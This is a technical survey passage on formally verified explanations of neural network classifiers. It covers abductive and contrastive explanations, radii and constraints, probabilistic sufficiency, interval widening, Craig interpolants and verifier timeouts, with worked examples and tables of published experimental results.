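Attributions estimated from the partial lists quickly approach the exact ones. LIME and SHAP took less than a second per image, but their figures show only that they disagree with formal feature attribution, which they were not designed to compute. For full-size images, Yu and colleagues had no exact values and compared shorter runs with a two-hour run of the same method. The estimates stabilized, but not necessarily at the right values. A partial list is not a random sample, so we can't calculate a margin of error from it. Yu and colleagues leave open whether the estimates converge quickly in general.

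Biradar and colleagues tested their indices on classifiers built to mislead LIME and SHAP. In each classifier, a boosted-tree model first predicts whether an input is real data. If so, a simple rule decides by race alone; otherwise, another rule uses one or two harmless features. LIME and SHAP query the classifier largely on artificial inputs, for which it uses the harmless features.

On the Compas data about criminal defendants, with two harmless features, LIME never ranked race first. The two counting indices ranked it first for about 85 per cent of defendants, and responsibility did so for 92 per cent. Responsibility also ranked each harmless feature first for 60 per cent, because it allows ties. These ties are expected because fixing race and the harmless features guarantees the class whenever both rules agree on it.

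The results on German credit data were less stable. In the main experiment, all three indices ranked gender first for at least 87 per cent of applicants. Over ten versions of the data, the counting indices ranked it first for an average of 53 per cent of applicants against the attack on LIME and 18 per cent against the attack on SHAP. SHAP itself did so for 2 per cent. Biradar and colleagues' conclusion that the indices resist these attacks is well supported for Compas, but not for the credit data.

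These methods would be slow if applied to neural networks. VeriX+ needed 28 seconds to compute one explanation for a digit, even with a tiny network. At that rate, listing 1,000 explanations would take almost eight hours.

### Is the choice arbitrary?

One report on a loan decision could name only the credit score and another only the bank balance, and both would be correct. The objection that this choice is arbitrary doesn't invalidate the proofs, but it does undermine any conclusion drawn from the fact that a report omits a feature.

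Listing every explanation would avoid the need to choose. This is practical for the example network, and the ten contrastive pairs can also be listed for the larger network. But for the network with 184,756 abductive explanations, no applicant could read the full list of either abductive or contrastive explanations.

Another approach is to select one explanation according to preferences instead of combining them all. Biradar and colleagues cite 2022 work by Gilles Audemard and colleagues, who do this. An applicant might prefer features that are easy to understand or check. Preferences give a reason for the choice, but it matters whose preferences are used, since a lender might prefer to leave out age.

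Aggregation takes every explanation into account, but the scores do not identify which sets of features guarantee the decision. For example, every feature has an attribution of 1/2 whether the explanations are {1, 2} and {3, 4} or {1, 3} and {2, 4}, but {1, 2} guarantees the decision only in the first case.

For neural networks, it takes less computation to report one explanation and mark its necessary features. Marking them takes at most one query per listed feature, because an unlisted feature cannot be necessary. In the example network, the user would learn that feature 1 is necessary and that feature 2 has a substitute. In the network of pairs, no feature is necessary, so the marks would not show which features can replace which. A regulator concerned about one feature, such as age, can instead ask whether it is relevant. The search is still hard, but it can stop at the first set that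 shows age to be relevant, and the lender cannot influence the answer by changing the traversal order.

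## Over which inputs must the guarantee hold?

An abductive explanation can change even if the network and the input stay the same, because it also depends on the allowed region. Within a radius ε of (1, 1, 1), the example network's "yes" has these explanations:

| Radius ε | Abductive explanations | Contrastive explanations |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.3 | the empty set | none |
| from 0.3 to just below 0.8 | {1} | {1} |
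| 0.8 or more | {1, 2} and {1, 3} | {1} and {2, 3} |

The thresholds 0.3 and 0.8 are the distances to the two counterfactuals found earlier. The first is (0.7, 1, 1). The second, found with feature 1 fixed, is (1, 0.2, 0.2), where x2 + x3 has dropped to 0.4. At 0.8 and above, the explanations are the same as for the whole domain.

The statement "{1} is an abductive explanation" is therefore true at a radius of 0.5 and false at 0.9, so it is incomplete without the radius. At 0.5, it means that x1 = 1 guarantees a "yes" as long as x2 and x3 stay at 0.5 or above. The guarantee does not extend to all inputs with x1 = 1, since (1, 0, 0) gets a "no".

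An empty explanation proves that no allowed change to any combination of features alters the class, a property verification researchers call local robustness. It doesn't show which features the decision depends on. At a radius of 0.2, the explanation is empty even though feature 1 still affects the score more than the others do.

### Explanations from robustness checks

Testing whether a set of features is sufficient within a radius is a local robustness check in which only the other features may change. In *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, Huang and Marques-Silva use this to compute explanations with any robustness tool that can hold chosen features fixed. Advances in robustness checking therefore carry over directly to computing explanations.

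They tested the idea on the 45 aircraft collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues had verified with Reluplex. These have five input features each and, at 300 ReLUs, were far larger than the networks that solvers could explain over the whole domain at the time. For each network they picked three random inputs and ran the deletion algorithm at two radii, with Marabou as the verifier and a limit of 4,800 seconds per query. Their detailed results add up as follows:

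| | Radius 0.05 | Radius 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average size, out of 5 features | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Empty explanations, out of 135 | 63 | 30 |
| Runs with at least one timeout, out of 135 | 6 | 29 |

Nearly half of the explanations were empty at a radius of 0.05. Fewer were empty at 0.1, but the runs took far longer. For one input whose explanation was empty at both radii, the run took 2.4 seconds at 0.05 and 2,206 seconds at 0.1. For another input, the reported explanation is empty at 0.1 but has two features at 0.05. This must be a mistake, because if no change of up to 0.1 alters the class, no change of up to 0.05 can.

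For the same reason, the smallest explanation never shrinks as the radius grows, but the explanation an algorithm returns can. In seven other cases, the deletion algorithm found a larger set at radius 0.05 than at 0.1. At the smaller radius, it can free an early feature that it would have to keep at the larger radius, and may then have to keep two later features instead.

Huang and Marques-Silva also state that the number of abductive explanations never falls as the radius grows, but an example in their paper contradicts this. A classifier with two features assigns (1, 1) to one class and (0.5, 0.5), (0, 1) and (1, 0) to the other. Suppose that within a radius of 0.5 around (1, 1), the class changes only if both features change. Fixing either feature is then enough to keep the class, so there are two explanations. At a radius of 1, changing either feature alone can change the class, so the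 only explanation contains both features.

### Choosing a radius

There is no general rule for choosing the radius. Huang and Marques-Silva say only that it depends on how much of the input space the explanation should cover, or on how much robustness the user wants. For a sensor, the known measurement error is a natural choice. For a loan application, a single radius makes sense only after someone has decided how large a difference in income counts as much as a given difference in age.

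The explanation also depends on how distance is measured. With feature 1 fixed, x2 and x3 must fall by a total of 1.6 to flip the example decision. {1} therefore remains the explanation up to a radius of 1.6 if the radius limits the sum of all changes, instead of 0.8 if it limits the largest change.

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) describes a restricted region as more feasible than letting features take any value, and *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) defines explanations relative to whatever region the user specifies. But restricting the region doesn't guarantee a short explanation. De Palma and colleagues show an example for a network with about 230,000 ReLUs, trained to resist small changes to its input. At a radius of 0.25, the explanation for one digit still contains a large part of the image. Their verifier ran out of time on many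 of those pixels, so some of them may be unnecessary.

Every radius is somewhat arbitrary, so reporting the radii at which the explanation changes, such as 0.3 and 0.8 in the example, would be more informative. Finding them takes repeated searches at different radii, which is feasible for five features but not yet for images.

### Which replacements count for a word?

It is less obvious what counts as a small change in text. A network receives each word as an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for words with similar uses. La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues (2021), in *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models*, treated each word as one feature, so that fixing a word fixes all its numbers. They looked for sets of words that guarantee a classifier's positive or negative label for a text, using as few words as possible or, more generally, the lowest total weight when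 some words are weighted more than others.

Two allowed regions have been compared for text inputs. One lets each number in a word's embedding change by up to a set radius. The other is the smallest box that contains the embeddings of the k words nearest to the original. A guarantee over this box covers every replacement of a word outside the explanation by one of its k neighbours. It also covers points in the box that correspond to no word, so the explanation may include words it would not need if only real replacements were allowed.

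The tests used 40 texts from each of three collections (film reviews from two sources, and tweets), with 10 to 100 words per text. The networks had up to six layers and about 20,000 parameters, and each word had only five numbers, which kept verification manageable. For the first kind of region, the published sizes and times appear to be midpoints and half-widths of ranges. Read that way, they give:

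| Radius | Words in the smallest explanation | Seconds, faster of the two algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 to 10 | 0.2 to 16 |
| 0.05 | 1 to 10 | 0.3 to 352 |
| 0.1 | 5 to 10 | 0.6 to 5,079 |

For the review "the gorgeously elaborate continuation of the lord of the rings", the smallest explanation was already the whole text at a radius of 0.1. La Malfa and colleagues conclude that if the guarantee had to hold over the whole domain, the explanation would usually be the entire text. They preferred the boxes for most experiments because k is easier to interpret than a distance between embeddings, and because verification was faster.

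Some explanations exposed a fault in the classifier. One network labelled the review "This one is not nearly as dreadful as expected" as negative, and its explanation included the word "not". La Malfa and colleagues infer that the network treated "not" as a sign of a bad review rather than as a word that reverses "dreadful".

They also used the method to look for bias. A user lists words that should not affect the verdict, such as people's names, and the algorithm searches for an explanation without them. If none exists, some allowed change to those words alone can flip the verdict. For a ten-word text that mentions the philosopher Derrida, every explanation at a radius of 0.05 had to include his name.

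Such a finding depends on the region as much as the explanation does. In another example, the names of an actor and a director could not be left out, but the box there spanned the 375 nearest words, and probably not all of them are plausible replacements for a name. La Malfa and colleagues also trained the embeddings on the same task, which tends to bring words of similar sentiment together. Replacing a word with its neighbours therefore mostly preserves the tone of the text, so the verdict is easier to guarantee than it would be with neighbours chosen by meaning.

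### Excluding impossible inputs

A small radius keeps the freed features near their original values, but it can still allow combinations that never occur, and it excludes realistic inputs that are farther away. Unrealistic combinations are a bigger problem when the guarantee must hold over the whole domain, because freed pixels can form any pattern of noise and freed medical features can describe a pregnant man. If only such inputs change the class, the solver still returns one as a counterexample, and the explanation gains a feature that no real case requires.

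In the example network, {1} is not sufficient when the guarantee must cover the whole domain, because of inputs such as (1, 0, 0). Suppose that real inputs always satisfy x2 + x3 ≥ 1, perhaps because the two features are overlapping shares that together cover a whole. With feature 1 fixed, the lowest score is then 0.6, so {1} is sufficient and is the only abductive explanation, which makes features 2 and 3 irrelevant to this decision.

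In *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, Gorji and Rubin develop this idea for classifiers with yes-or-no features. If doctors never prescribe drugs A and B together, the explanation "A was prescribed and B was not" shortens to "A was prescribed". Formally, they look for the abductive explanations of the statement "if the input satisfies the constraint, then the class is yes". An input that violates the constraint makes this statement true automatically, so it can't be a counterexample.

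Assigning every impossible input to the class "no" makes each one a counterexample to a "yes", so an explanation of a "yes" has to include enough features to rule all of them out.

Constraints never make the shortest explanation longer. A set that suffices over all inputs also suffices over the possible ones, so it contains an explanation that takes the constraint into account. The number of explanations can increase, though. Gorji and Rubin trained a decision tree on 6,945 patients with head injuries to predict whether they would recover well. The data record each patient's age group, for example, as a series of yes-or-no features of which exactly one is true. For one patient, ignoring this constraint gave a single explanation:

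not in age group 6, not in age group 7, motor score 5, pupil category 1

With the constraint, a second one appeared:

age group 1, motor score 5, pupil category 1

The second is shorter, but the first covers more patients because it applies to every age group except two. Gorji and Rubin return both, since choosing between them requires preferring brevity or generality. In 2023, Martin Cooper and Leila Amgoud proposed using this coverage, the set of inputs to which an explanation applies, to discard redundant explanations.

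Constraints can also make explanations harder to follow. Gorji and Rubin trained another decision tree to recognise finished games of noughts and crosses that X has won. For one board, there were 8 explanations without constraints, 11 when no square could hold both symbols, and 46 when X also had to move first and the players had to alternate. One of the 46 consists of three empty squares and a nought in a corner. It guarantees that the tree answers "X won" even though it includes no crosses. To see why it is right, a reader has to work out that O could not have won and that the game was not a draw.

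A linear constraint such as x2 + x3 ≥ 1 can be added directly to a MILP encoding of a neural network. It is harder to add to bound propagation, which usually starts from a separate range for each feature and so cannot express a relation between two features. If the verifier ignores the constraint, its proofs remain valid, but the explanations may be longer than necessary.

The guarantee also does not cover inputs that break the constraint. The example network outputs "no" at (1, 0.1, 0.2), even though feature 1 has its original value. If an applicant can submit such values, either the software must reject them or the explanation must not rely on the constraint.

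### Inputs that resemble the data

Nobody can write down a constraint that separates images of digits from all other arrangements of pixels. One substitute is to count only counterexamples that appear in a dataset. This is easy to check, but it guarantees nothing about new inputs, and a small dataset makes almost any set of features look sufficient. If the dataset for the example network contained only (1, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 0), each feature alone would appear to guarantee the "yes".

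Another option is to train a second network, a detector, to accept inputs that resemble the data. The solver then searches for an input that the detector accepts and the classifier assigns to another class. The query must encode both networks, so a classifier that is easy to verify alone can become hard to explain. Guy Amir, Shahaf Bassan and Guy Katz showed in 2024 that the difficulty of explaining a model depends on both the model and the distribution of inputs.

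The value of the proof then depends on how well the detector identifies real inputs. Suppose real inputs satisfy x2 + x3 ≥ 1. If the detector accepts all inputs with x2 + x3 ≥ 0.9, {1} still suffices in the example, because the class changes only at 0.4. If it accepts all inputs with x2 + x3 ≥ 0.3, the solver finds a counterexample and the explanation grows again. A detector that wrongly rejects real inputs is more dangerous, because it can make an explanation too short and the proof does not show the error.

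### Sufficient with high probability

Instead of excluding unlikely inputs, one can tolerate a small share of exceptions. A set of features S is sufficient with probability δ if

P(κ(x) = κ(v), given that xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in S) ≥ δ

where the freed features follow some chosen distribution. With δ = 1 this is almost the original definition, except that exceptions with zero probability don't count.

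In the example at (1, 1, 1), suppose each freed feature is drawn independently and uniformly from [0, 1]. With feature 1 fixed, the class changes only if x2 + x3 is at most 0.4. These inputs form a triangle of area 0.4²/2 = 0.08, so the decision holds with probability 0.92. With features 2 and 3 fixed, it holds with probability only 0.3. A user who accepts δ = 0.9 therefore gets the explanation {1}, while δ = 0.95 still requires two features.

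Leaving out one feature does more harm than the figure of 8 per cent suggests, because the exceptions are not spread evenly over all applicants. Everyone with low values of both x2 and x3 gets a "no", so the explanation is wrong for all of them.

The probability also depends on the chosen distribution. It falls to 0.8 if features 2 and 3 are always equal, and to 0.75 if each is 0 or 1 with equal chance. If real inputs satisfy x2 + x3 ≥ 1, it is 1. For images, sampling pixels independently and uniformly mostly produces noise, and a high probability over noise is weak evidence about photographs.

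Fixing more features can lower the probability, whereas a guarantee proved for all inputs still holds when more features are fixed. At the input (1, 0.5, 0), the example network also answers "yes", and fixing feature 1 alone again gives a probability of 0.92. Fixing feature 3 at 0 as well lowers the probability to 0.6, because x2 must then exceed 0.4 with no contribution from x3. With δ = 0.9 and the order 2, 3, 1, the deletion algorithm keeps feature 2, frees feature 3, and ends with {1, 2}, although {1} is enough. Testing each feature once therefore no longer ensures a minimal result.

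For a given set, the probability is easy to estimate by running the network, whatever its size, on random inputs. If 1,000 runs all return the original class, then with 95 per cent confidence, exceptions make up less than 0.3 per cent of the distribution. Finding a smallest set whose probability reaches δ is much harder, and Huang and Marques-Silva thought practical methods were unlikely to scale to deep networks.

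Explanations that preserve the class with high probability can still fail to guarantee it, as La Malfa and colleagues found when they tested explanations from Anchors. This method, which Marco Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2018, looks for a few words that preserve the class in nearly all of the altered texts it samples. For a fully connected network on film reviews, the class held in 99.6 per cent of cases on average, but only 12.5 per cent of the explanations guaranteed it when each remaining word could vary within the box around its 15 nearest neighbours. For a convolutional network, with boxes around 25 neighbours, the average was 99.5 per cent and none of the explanations guaranteed the class.

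Part of the gap arises because the two tests cover different inputs. Anchors samples real words, whereas a counterexample inside a box may not correspond to any possible text. An explanation that failed the second test could therefore still hold for every replacement by a neighbouring word. Checking this would require running the network on every combination of replacements, and with 15 alternatives for each of ten freed words there are already 16¹⁰ combinations, or about a trillion.

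## Can an explanation give ranges instead of exact values?

Enlarging the allowed region lets the freed features vary more, but the fixed features must still keep their exact given values. In the example network, the rule "if x1 = 1 and x2 = 1, then yes" therefore covers only one edge of the cube, although the network also outputs "yes" for many nearby inputs.

An explanation that requires an exact value for a continuous feature rarely matches a second case. *Delivering Inflated Explanations* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a patient's height. An explanation that requires exactly 1.825 metres is less useful than one that allows anything from 1.75 to 1.84 metres.

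### Widening one feature at a time

An inflated explanation starts from an abductive explanation S and replaces each fixed value vᵢ with a set of values Eᵢ that contains it:

For every x in R: whenever xᵢ is in Eᵢ for all i in S, κ(x) = κ(v).

Each set must also be as large as possible, so that adding values to any one of them would break the guarantee.

The algorithm by Izza and colleagues widens the features of S in some order. For a numerical feature, it first uses the verifier to check whether the feature can rise to its maximum. If not, it raises the upper limit in small steps until a proof fails, or finds the limit by binary search. It does the same for the lower limit. For a feature such as colour, it tries to add the other values one by one. Every test covers the whole widened set, so the result is sound even if the search stops early.

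In one of their examples, a student's score is the higher of an optional project mark and a weighted average of quiz (30 per cent), exam (60 per cent) and homework (10 per cent). A score from 7 to just below 9 earns a B. For a student with 5 in the quiz, 10 in the exam, 5 in the homework and 8 for the project, one abductive explanation is "quiz = 5 and project = 8". Widening the values in steps of 0.2 gives "quiz from 0 to 6.6 and project from 7 to 8.8". The quiz needs an upper limit because a higher mark, combined with full marks in the exam and homework, would earn an A.

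The order of widening makes no difference to the grade, because neither range depends on the other. In the example network it matters a great deal. With x2 = 1 and x3 free, the lowest score is 2·x1 − 1.4, so widening x1 first gives

x1 > 0.7 and x2 = 1

Feature 2 now has no room left, because any lower value would flip the decision for some x1 just above 0.7. Widening x2 first gives

x1 = 1 and x2 > 0.4

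and then x1 has no room. Both results satisfy the definition, and both still fix one feature to a single value.

Stopping early can therefore produce a better explanation. With steps of 0.1, the search lowers x1 only to 0.8, because the score at 0.7 can be exactly 0. That leaves enough margin to lower x2 to 0.9. Kolárik, Fedyukovich and colleagues (2026) likewise note in *Formally Explaining Neural Network Classification* that the first features in the order usually get the widest intervals, and that a fixed limit on widening steps may yield a larger region overall.

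Izza and colleagues also extend the duality between abductive and contrastive explanations to ranges. An inflated contrastive explanation lists the features to change and a set of new values for each, and some combination of those values flips the decision. Every inflated abductive explanation must share at least one feature with every inflated contrastive one where their sets of values do not overlap. Otherwise a single input could satisfy both explanations and would have two classes.

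The tests of the widening algorithm used random forests, not neural networks. Across 38 datasets with 4 to 64 features, producing an inflated explanation took 7 seconds on average, and the slowest dataset averaged 144 seconds. Widening had no effect on three datasets. A yes-or-no feature, for example, can never be widened, because adding its only other value would free it completely, and an abductive explanation contains no feature that can be freed.

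The search is easier for forests because a tree compares each feature with a limited number of thresholds, and its output doesn't change as the feature moves between two neighbouring thresholds. A neural network has no such thresholds. For a pixel with 256 grey levels, binary search needs up to about eight queries in each direction, so widening a 180-pixel explanation could take nearly 2,900 queries, compared with the 784 needed to find the explanation.

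### Relating features to each other

In the example network, a lower x1 is acceptable if x2 is high enough. The single inequality 2·x1 + x2 > 2.4 expresses this trade-off, which separate intervals cannot do. It guarantees a "yes" for every x3 and covers both intervals found above.

Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues (2025), in *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification*, call a formula a space explanation if every input that satisfies it receives the class in question. Abductive and inflated explanations are special cases, but so are the bare description of the given input and the complete rule for the class. The definition therefore guarantees that an explanation is correct, but not that it is useful.

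To find a useful formula, Labbaf and colleagues use Craig interpolation, named after the logician William Craig, who published the underlying theorem in 1957. Suppose two formulas A and B contradict each other. A Craig interpolant is a formula I with three properties:

- A implies I.
- I still contradicts B.
- I uses only variables that occur in both A and B.

Here A describes the input, and B combines the network's equations, the limits of the domain and the requirement that the class be different. By the first property, the interpolant covers every input that A covers. By the second, no input that the interpolant covers gets a different class. By the third, the interpolant contains none of the network's internal variables, because A and B share only the input features.

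The solver constructs the interpolant from its proof that A and B contradict each other. For linear inequalities, such a proof consists of multipliers, like those in Marabou's certificates, that combine the inequalities into an impossible one. *Craig Interpolation in Program Verification* (2026) traces this method to Farkas' lemma, which states that such multipliers exist whenever a system of linear inequalities has no solution.

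Let A be "x1 = 1 and x2 = 1". The proof splits the third ReLU into its two cases:

| Third unit | A implies | Another class requires |
|---|---|---|
| inactive | 2·x1 + x2 = 3 | 2·x1 + x2 ≤ 2.4 |
| active | 2·x1 = 2 | 2·x1 ≤ 1.4 |

In the inactive case, the network can predict another class only if 2·x1 + x2 + x3 is at most 2.4. Since x3 is never negative, this gives the inequality in the table. Any threshold between the two sides separates them. *A Survey of Satisfiability Modulo Theory* (2016) describes this step geometrically as finding a plane that separates two regions with flat sides.

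The choice of threshold determines how much the explanation covers. A strong interpolant stays close to A and requires 2·x1 + x2 ≥ 3, so within the cube it covers no more inputs than the original explanation. A weak interpolant extends as far as B allows and requires only 2·x1 + x2 > 2.4. A threshold of 2.7 is halfway between the two.

Since the explanation has to exclude the other class in both cases, the weak interpolant is

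2·x1 + x2 > 2.4 and x1 > 0.7

The second condition is unnecessary because the first already forces x1 above 0.7, given that x2 cannot exceed 1. A solver can remove such conditions by computing an unsatisfiable core, which is a subset of the conditions that still contradicts B. The core is irreducible if removing any of its conditions would end the contradiction. In the example, the irreducible core is the single condition 2·x1 + x2 > 2.4. An abductive explanation is also an irreducible core, drawn from the equations that fix each feature to its given value.

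The regions differ greatly in size:

| Explanation | Share of the cube |
|---|---|
| x1 = 1 and x2 = 1 | 0 |
| x1 > 0.7 and x2 = 1 | 0 |
| x1 > 0.85 and x2 > 0.7 (largest possible box with x3 free) | 4.5% |
| 2·x1 + x2 > 2.4 | 9% |
| 2·x1 + x2 + x3 > 2.4 and x1 > 0.7 | 22.2% |

The last row is the complete rule for "yes". Interpolation can find it by starting from all three features of (1, 1, 1) instead of from {1, 2}. But from the same starting point, the solver could also prove the inactive case impossible using the fact that x2 + x3 is 2, since an inactive unit requires it to be at most 1. The weak interpolant would then be "x1 > 0.7 and x2 + x3 > 1", which covers 15 per cent of the cube. The explanation therefore depends on which proof the solver finds, much as an abductive explanation depends on the traversal order.

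*Bayesian Interpolants as Explanations for Neural Inferences* (2020) used interpolants as explanations before this work. It applied a statistical version of the idea to the hidden layers of neural networks, but without the logical guarantee.

### Experiments with SpEXplAIn

Labbaf and colleagues built their method into a tool called SpEXplAIn, which uses the SMT solver OpenSMT2. They used it to explain the decisions of three networks, with guarantees over the whole input domain. The table gives average results for weak interpolants computed directly from the given input.

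| Task | Input features | Hidden units | Inequalities per explanation | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack risk | 13 | 50 | 51 | 0.04 |
| Obesity level | 15 | 10, 20 and 10 | 46 | 0.30 |
| Handwritten digits | 784 | 200 | 209 | 10.42 |

These times are short because the method needs only one query, and an easy one. With every feature fixed, the solver has little more to do than calculate the network's output. Interpolation becomes slower when the starting point leaves some features free, as the results for the heart attack network show:

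| Explanation | Features not held to one value | Equations or inequalities | Solver calls | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abductive | 38% | 8.1 | 13 | 0.08 |
| Abductive, widened to intervals | 79% | 9.3 | 40.4 | 0.53 |
| Interpolant from the input | 100% | 51.0 | 1 | 0.04 |
| Interpolant from the abductive explanation | 100% | 45.3 | 1 | 0.39 |
| Interpolant from the intervals | 100% | 63.5 | 1 | 2.53 |

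The call counts in the last two rows exclude the calls needed to compute the starting point. Labbaf and colleagues wrote the interval method themselves because the existing one was for tree models. They strictly limited its attempts to widen intervals, so a longer search might have produced wider ones.

A figure of 100 per cent means that every feature can vary at least slightly, but it doesn't show how far. *Interpreting Logical Explanations of Classifying Neural Networks* (Leopardi, Labbaf and colleagues, 2026) estimated the volumes for the heart attack network by drawing random points and counting how many fell inside each explanation. On average, weak interpolants covered 0.35 per cent of the domain and strong ones less than 0.001 per cent. The first figure is larger than it looks, because a box with that volume in 13 dimensions can span about 65 per cent of every feature's range. Some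 of the volume is meaningless, however, because the solver treats the number of major blood vessels as continuous and so includes patients with 1.5 of them.

An interpolant is guaranteed to cover more than an interval explanation only if it starts from that explanation. Labbaf and colleagues compared interpolants and intervals that started from the same patient, and neither region contained the other in any comparison. The intervals reached further in some directions and the interpolants in others.

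### Comparison with VeriX

Labbaf and colleagues also compared how the running times of SpEXplAIn and VeriX grow with image size and the number of hidden layers. In the first test, they enlarged the digit images from 10 by 10 to 50 by 50 pixels, using a network with two hidden layers of 50 units. VeriX slowed down steeply because it makes one query per pixel, while SpEXplAIn's running time stayed fairly stable. When they increased the number of hidden layers from one to four, SpEXplAIn slowed down more than VeriX. They attribute this to SpEXplAIn's use of OpenSMT2, which has no optimisations for neural networks, whereas VeriX uses a specialised verifier.

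The comparison is with the original VeriX, not the faster VeriX+. The tools also do different things, as Labbaf and colleagues acknowledge. VeriX searches for a minimal set of pixels, while a single interpolation does not try to find the shortest formula or the largest region.

*Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) introduces faster ways to compute interpolants. It repeats the comparison with 100 explanations per network, counting each timeout as twice the time limit. VeriX was much slower on images but slightly faster than all the new methods on the heart attack data. This fits the earlier finding that having many input features slows VeriX down. To assess generality, the paper visually compares the explanations of three digits, which is too few to establish a general advantage.

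### Longer formulas

Few people could understand the weak interpolants for the heart attack network, which had 51 inequalities that each combined up to 13 medical measurements. Computing an irreducible core reduced this to 6.4 inequalities on average, but took 8 seconds instead of less than one. The computation timed out on the other two networks. Even 6.4 inequalities can be harder to read than the 8.1 equations of an abductive explanation, because each equation involves only one feature.

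SpEXplAIn can also widen a few chosen features and keep the others fixed at their original values. The result is easy to plot for two features, but it applies only to inputs that share the fixed values. In the example network, widening only x1 and x2 at (1, 1, 1) gives x1 > 0.7 with any x2, provided that x3 = 1. For one patient, such a plot linked high risk to greater age and lower blood pressure. Labbaf and colleagues say this resembles a real-world relationship, but doctors regard high blood pressure as a risk factor. The formula is guaranteed to describe what the network does for such patients, and a doctor might see it as a reason to distrust the network.

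Leopardi and colleagues summarise a region by the longest line segment they can find inside it. For age and cholesterol, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1, one segment was

0.3 ≤ age ≤ 1 and cholesterol = 0.24 − 0.096·age

The summary is short, and it still guarantees the class because the whole segment lies inside the region. But a line has no volume, so the summary leaves out most of the inputs that the interpolant had added. For digits, Leopardi and colleagues display the darkest image in the region, which shows how bright each pixel has to be. The images from strong interpolants looked clearer than those from weak ones, although strong interpolants cover less. They consider these summaries usable by physicians but did not test them with physicians.

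## What is left of the guarantee when the verifier can answer "unknown"?

A verifier answers "unknown" when its bounds are too loose to settle a query or it runs out of time. The algorithm computing the explanation must then either fix or free the feature it was testing.

### Interval bounds

Loose bounds usually come from bound propagation, which also makes modern verifiers fast. Its simplest form, interval bound propagation, replaces every number in the network's calculation with a range. If each input i of a weighted sum lies between lᵢ and uᵢ, the sum is lowest when inputs with positive weights are at lᵢ and inputs with negative weights are at uᵢ. It is highest when these are swapped. A ReLU then turns the range from l to u into the range from max(0, l) to max(0, u).

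To test whether {1, 2} is sufficient in the example network, we fix x1 and x2 at 1 and free x3:

| Quantity | Range |
|---|---|
| x3 | 0 to 1 |
| second unit, ReLU(x2 + x3) | 1 to 2 |
| third unit, ReLU(x2 + x3 − 1) | 0 to 1 |
| g = 2 + second unit − third unit − 2.4 | −0.4 to 1.6 |

The true score is 0.6 for every x3. The bound of −0.4 combines the second unit's lowest output, which requires x3 = 0, with the third unit's highest, which requires x3 = 1. Both ranges are correct, but they don't reflect that both units depend on x3. The query ends undecided because the negative lower bound can't rule out a negative score and there is no counterexample to find. Boumazouza and colleagues call this a "don't know" state.

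### Linear bounds

Linear bound propagation keeps track of shared features. It starts from the score and works backwards, replacing each layer's outputs with linear expressions in the previous layer's outputs, until only the input features remain. This works because a linear combination of linear bounds is again a linear bound, as *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) points out.

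With x1 and x2 fixed at 1, none of the three ReLUs can receive a negative number, so each passes on its input unchanged. Substituting these inputs into the score gives

g = 2·x1 + (x2 + x3) − (x2 + x3 − 1) − 2.4 = 2·x1 − 1.4

The freed feature cancels, and the lower bound is exactly 0.6, which proves that {1, 2} is sufficient. Every unit is linear on this region, and *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) notes that linear bound propagation adds no error when it combines linear functions.

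The method needs the range of each unit's input to determine whether the unit is always active. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2024) describes how to find these ranges by treating each hidden layer as the output and running the same procedure on it.

If a unit's input a can be negative or positive, no single line matches the ReLU. The method then encloses it between two lines. For a range from l to u, with l below zero and u above it, these are

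α·a ≤ ReLU(a) ≤ u·(a − l)/(u − l)

where the slope α can be any number from 0 to 1.

Suppose only x1 is fixed at 1. The third unit's input then ranges from −1 to 1, and the upper line is (x2 + x3)/2. Because the third unit lowers the score, a lower bound on the score uses this upper line:

g ≥ 2 + (x2 + x3) − (x2 + x3)/2 − 2.4 = −0.4 + (x2 + x3)/2

The bound is lowest at x2 = x3 = 0, where it equals −0.4, which suggests trying the input (1, 0, 0). The bound alone doesn't prove that this input is a counterexample, but running the network on it gives a score of −0.4, so it is one. The verifier used by De Palma and colleagues also collects such candidate inputs while it computes bounds.

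The deletion algorithm can therefore return different sets with the two kinds of bounds. In the order 1, 2, 3 it runs as follows:

| Feature tested | With intervals | With linear bounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.4, counterexample (0, 1, 1): stays fixed | −1.4, counterexample (0, 1, 1): stays fixed |
| 2 | −0.4, undecided: stays fixed | 0.6, proved: becomes free |
| 3 | −0.4, undecided: stays fixed | −0.4, counterexample (1, 0, 0): stays fixed |
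| Result | {1, 2, 3} | {1, 3} |

In larger networks, linear bounds are usually loose too, because many units can be either active or inactive and each one adds error. Verifiers then split the problem into cases by branch-and-bound and compute new bounds for each. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on a leading verifier, reports that the verifier can process tens of thousands of subregions at once on a graphics processor. Some queries still run out of time.

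### What an undecided query costs

The set {1, 2, 3} is useless as an explanation, but it is still sufficient. Undecided queries can leave an explanation non-minimal, but it remains sufficient because the deletion algorithm frees a feature only after the verifier proves that doing so cannot change the prediction.

A timeout also amounts to an "unknown" answer, even from a verifier that would be complete with unlimited time. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) treats every timeout as if the verifier had found a counterexample, to keep the result sound. The opposite policy would free a feature whenever the verifier finds no counterexample. If the verifier missed the counterexample (1, 0, 0), the algorithm would free features 2 and 3 and report {1}, which does not guarantee the decision.

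Wu and colleagues' tests on digits and traffic signs, using bound propagation alone, showed that the loss of minimality can be large or small.

If a feature stays fixed because the verifier found a counterexample, the final set would not be sufficient without it, so every abductive explanation inside that set must contain it. A feature that stays fixed because the verifier answered "unknown" may be unnecessary. If the algorithm keeps 100 pixels and has counterexamples for 60 of them, any abductive explanation among the 100 has between 60 and 100 pixels. Reporting the two groups separately would show users how far the set might shrink.

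Contrastive explanations also lose only minimality. When the verifier returns "unknown", the algorithm leaves the tested feature free. The resulting set may be larger than necessary, but changing the features in it can still flip the decision.

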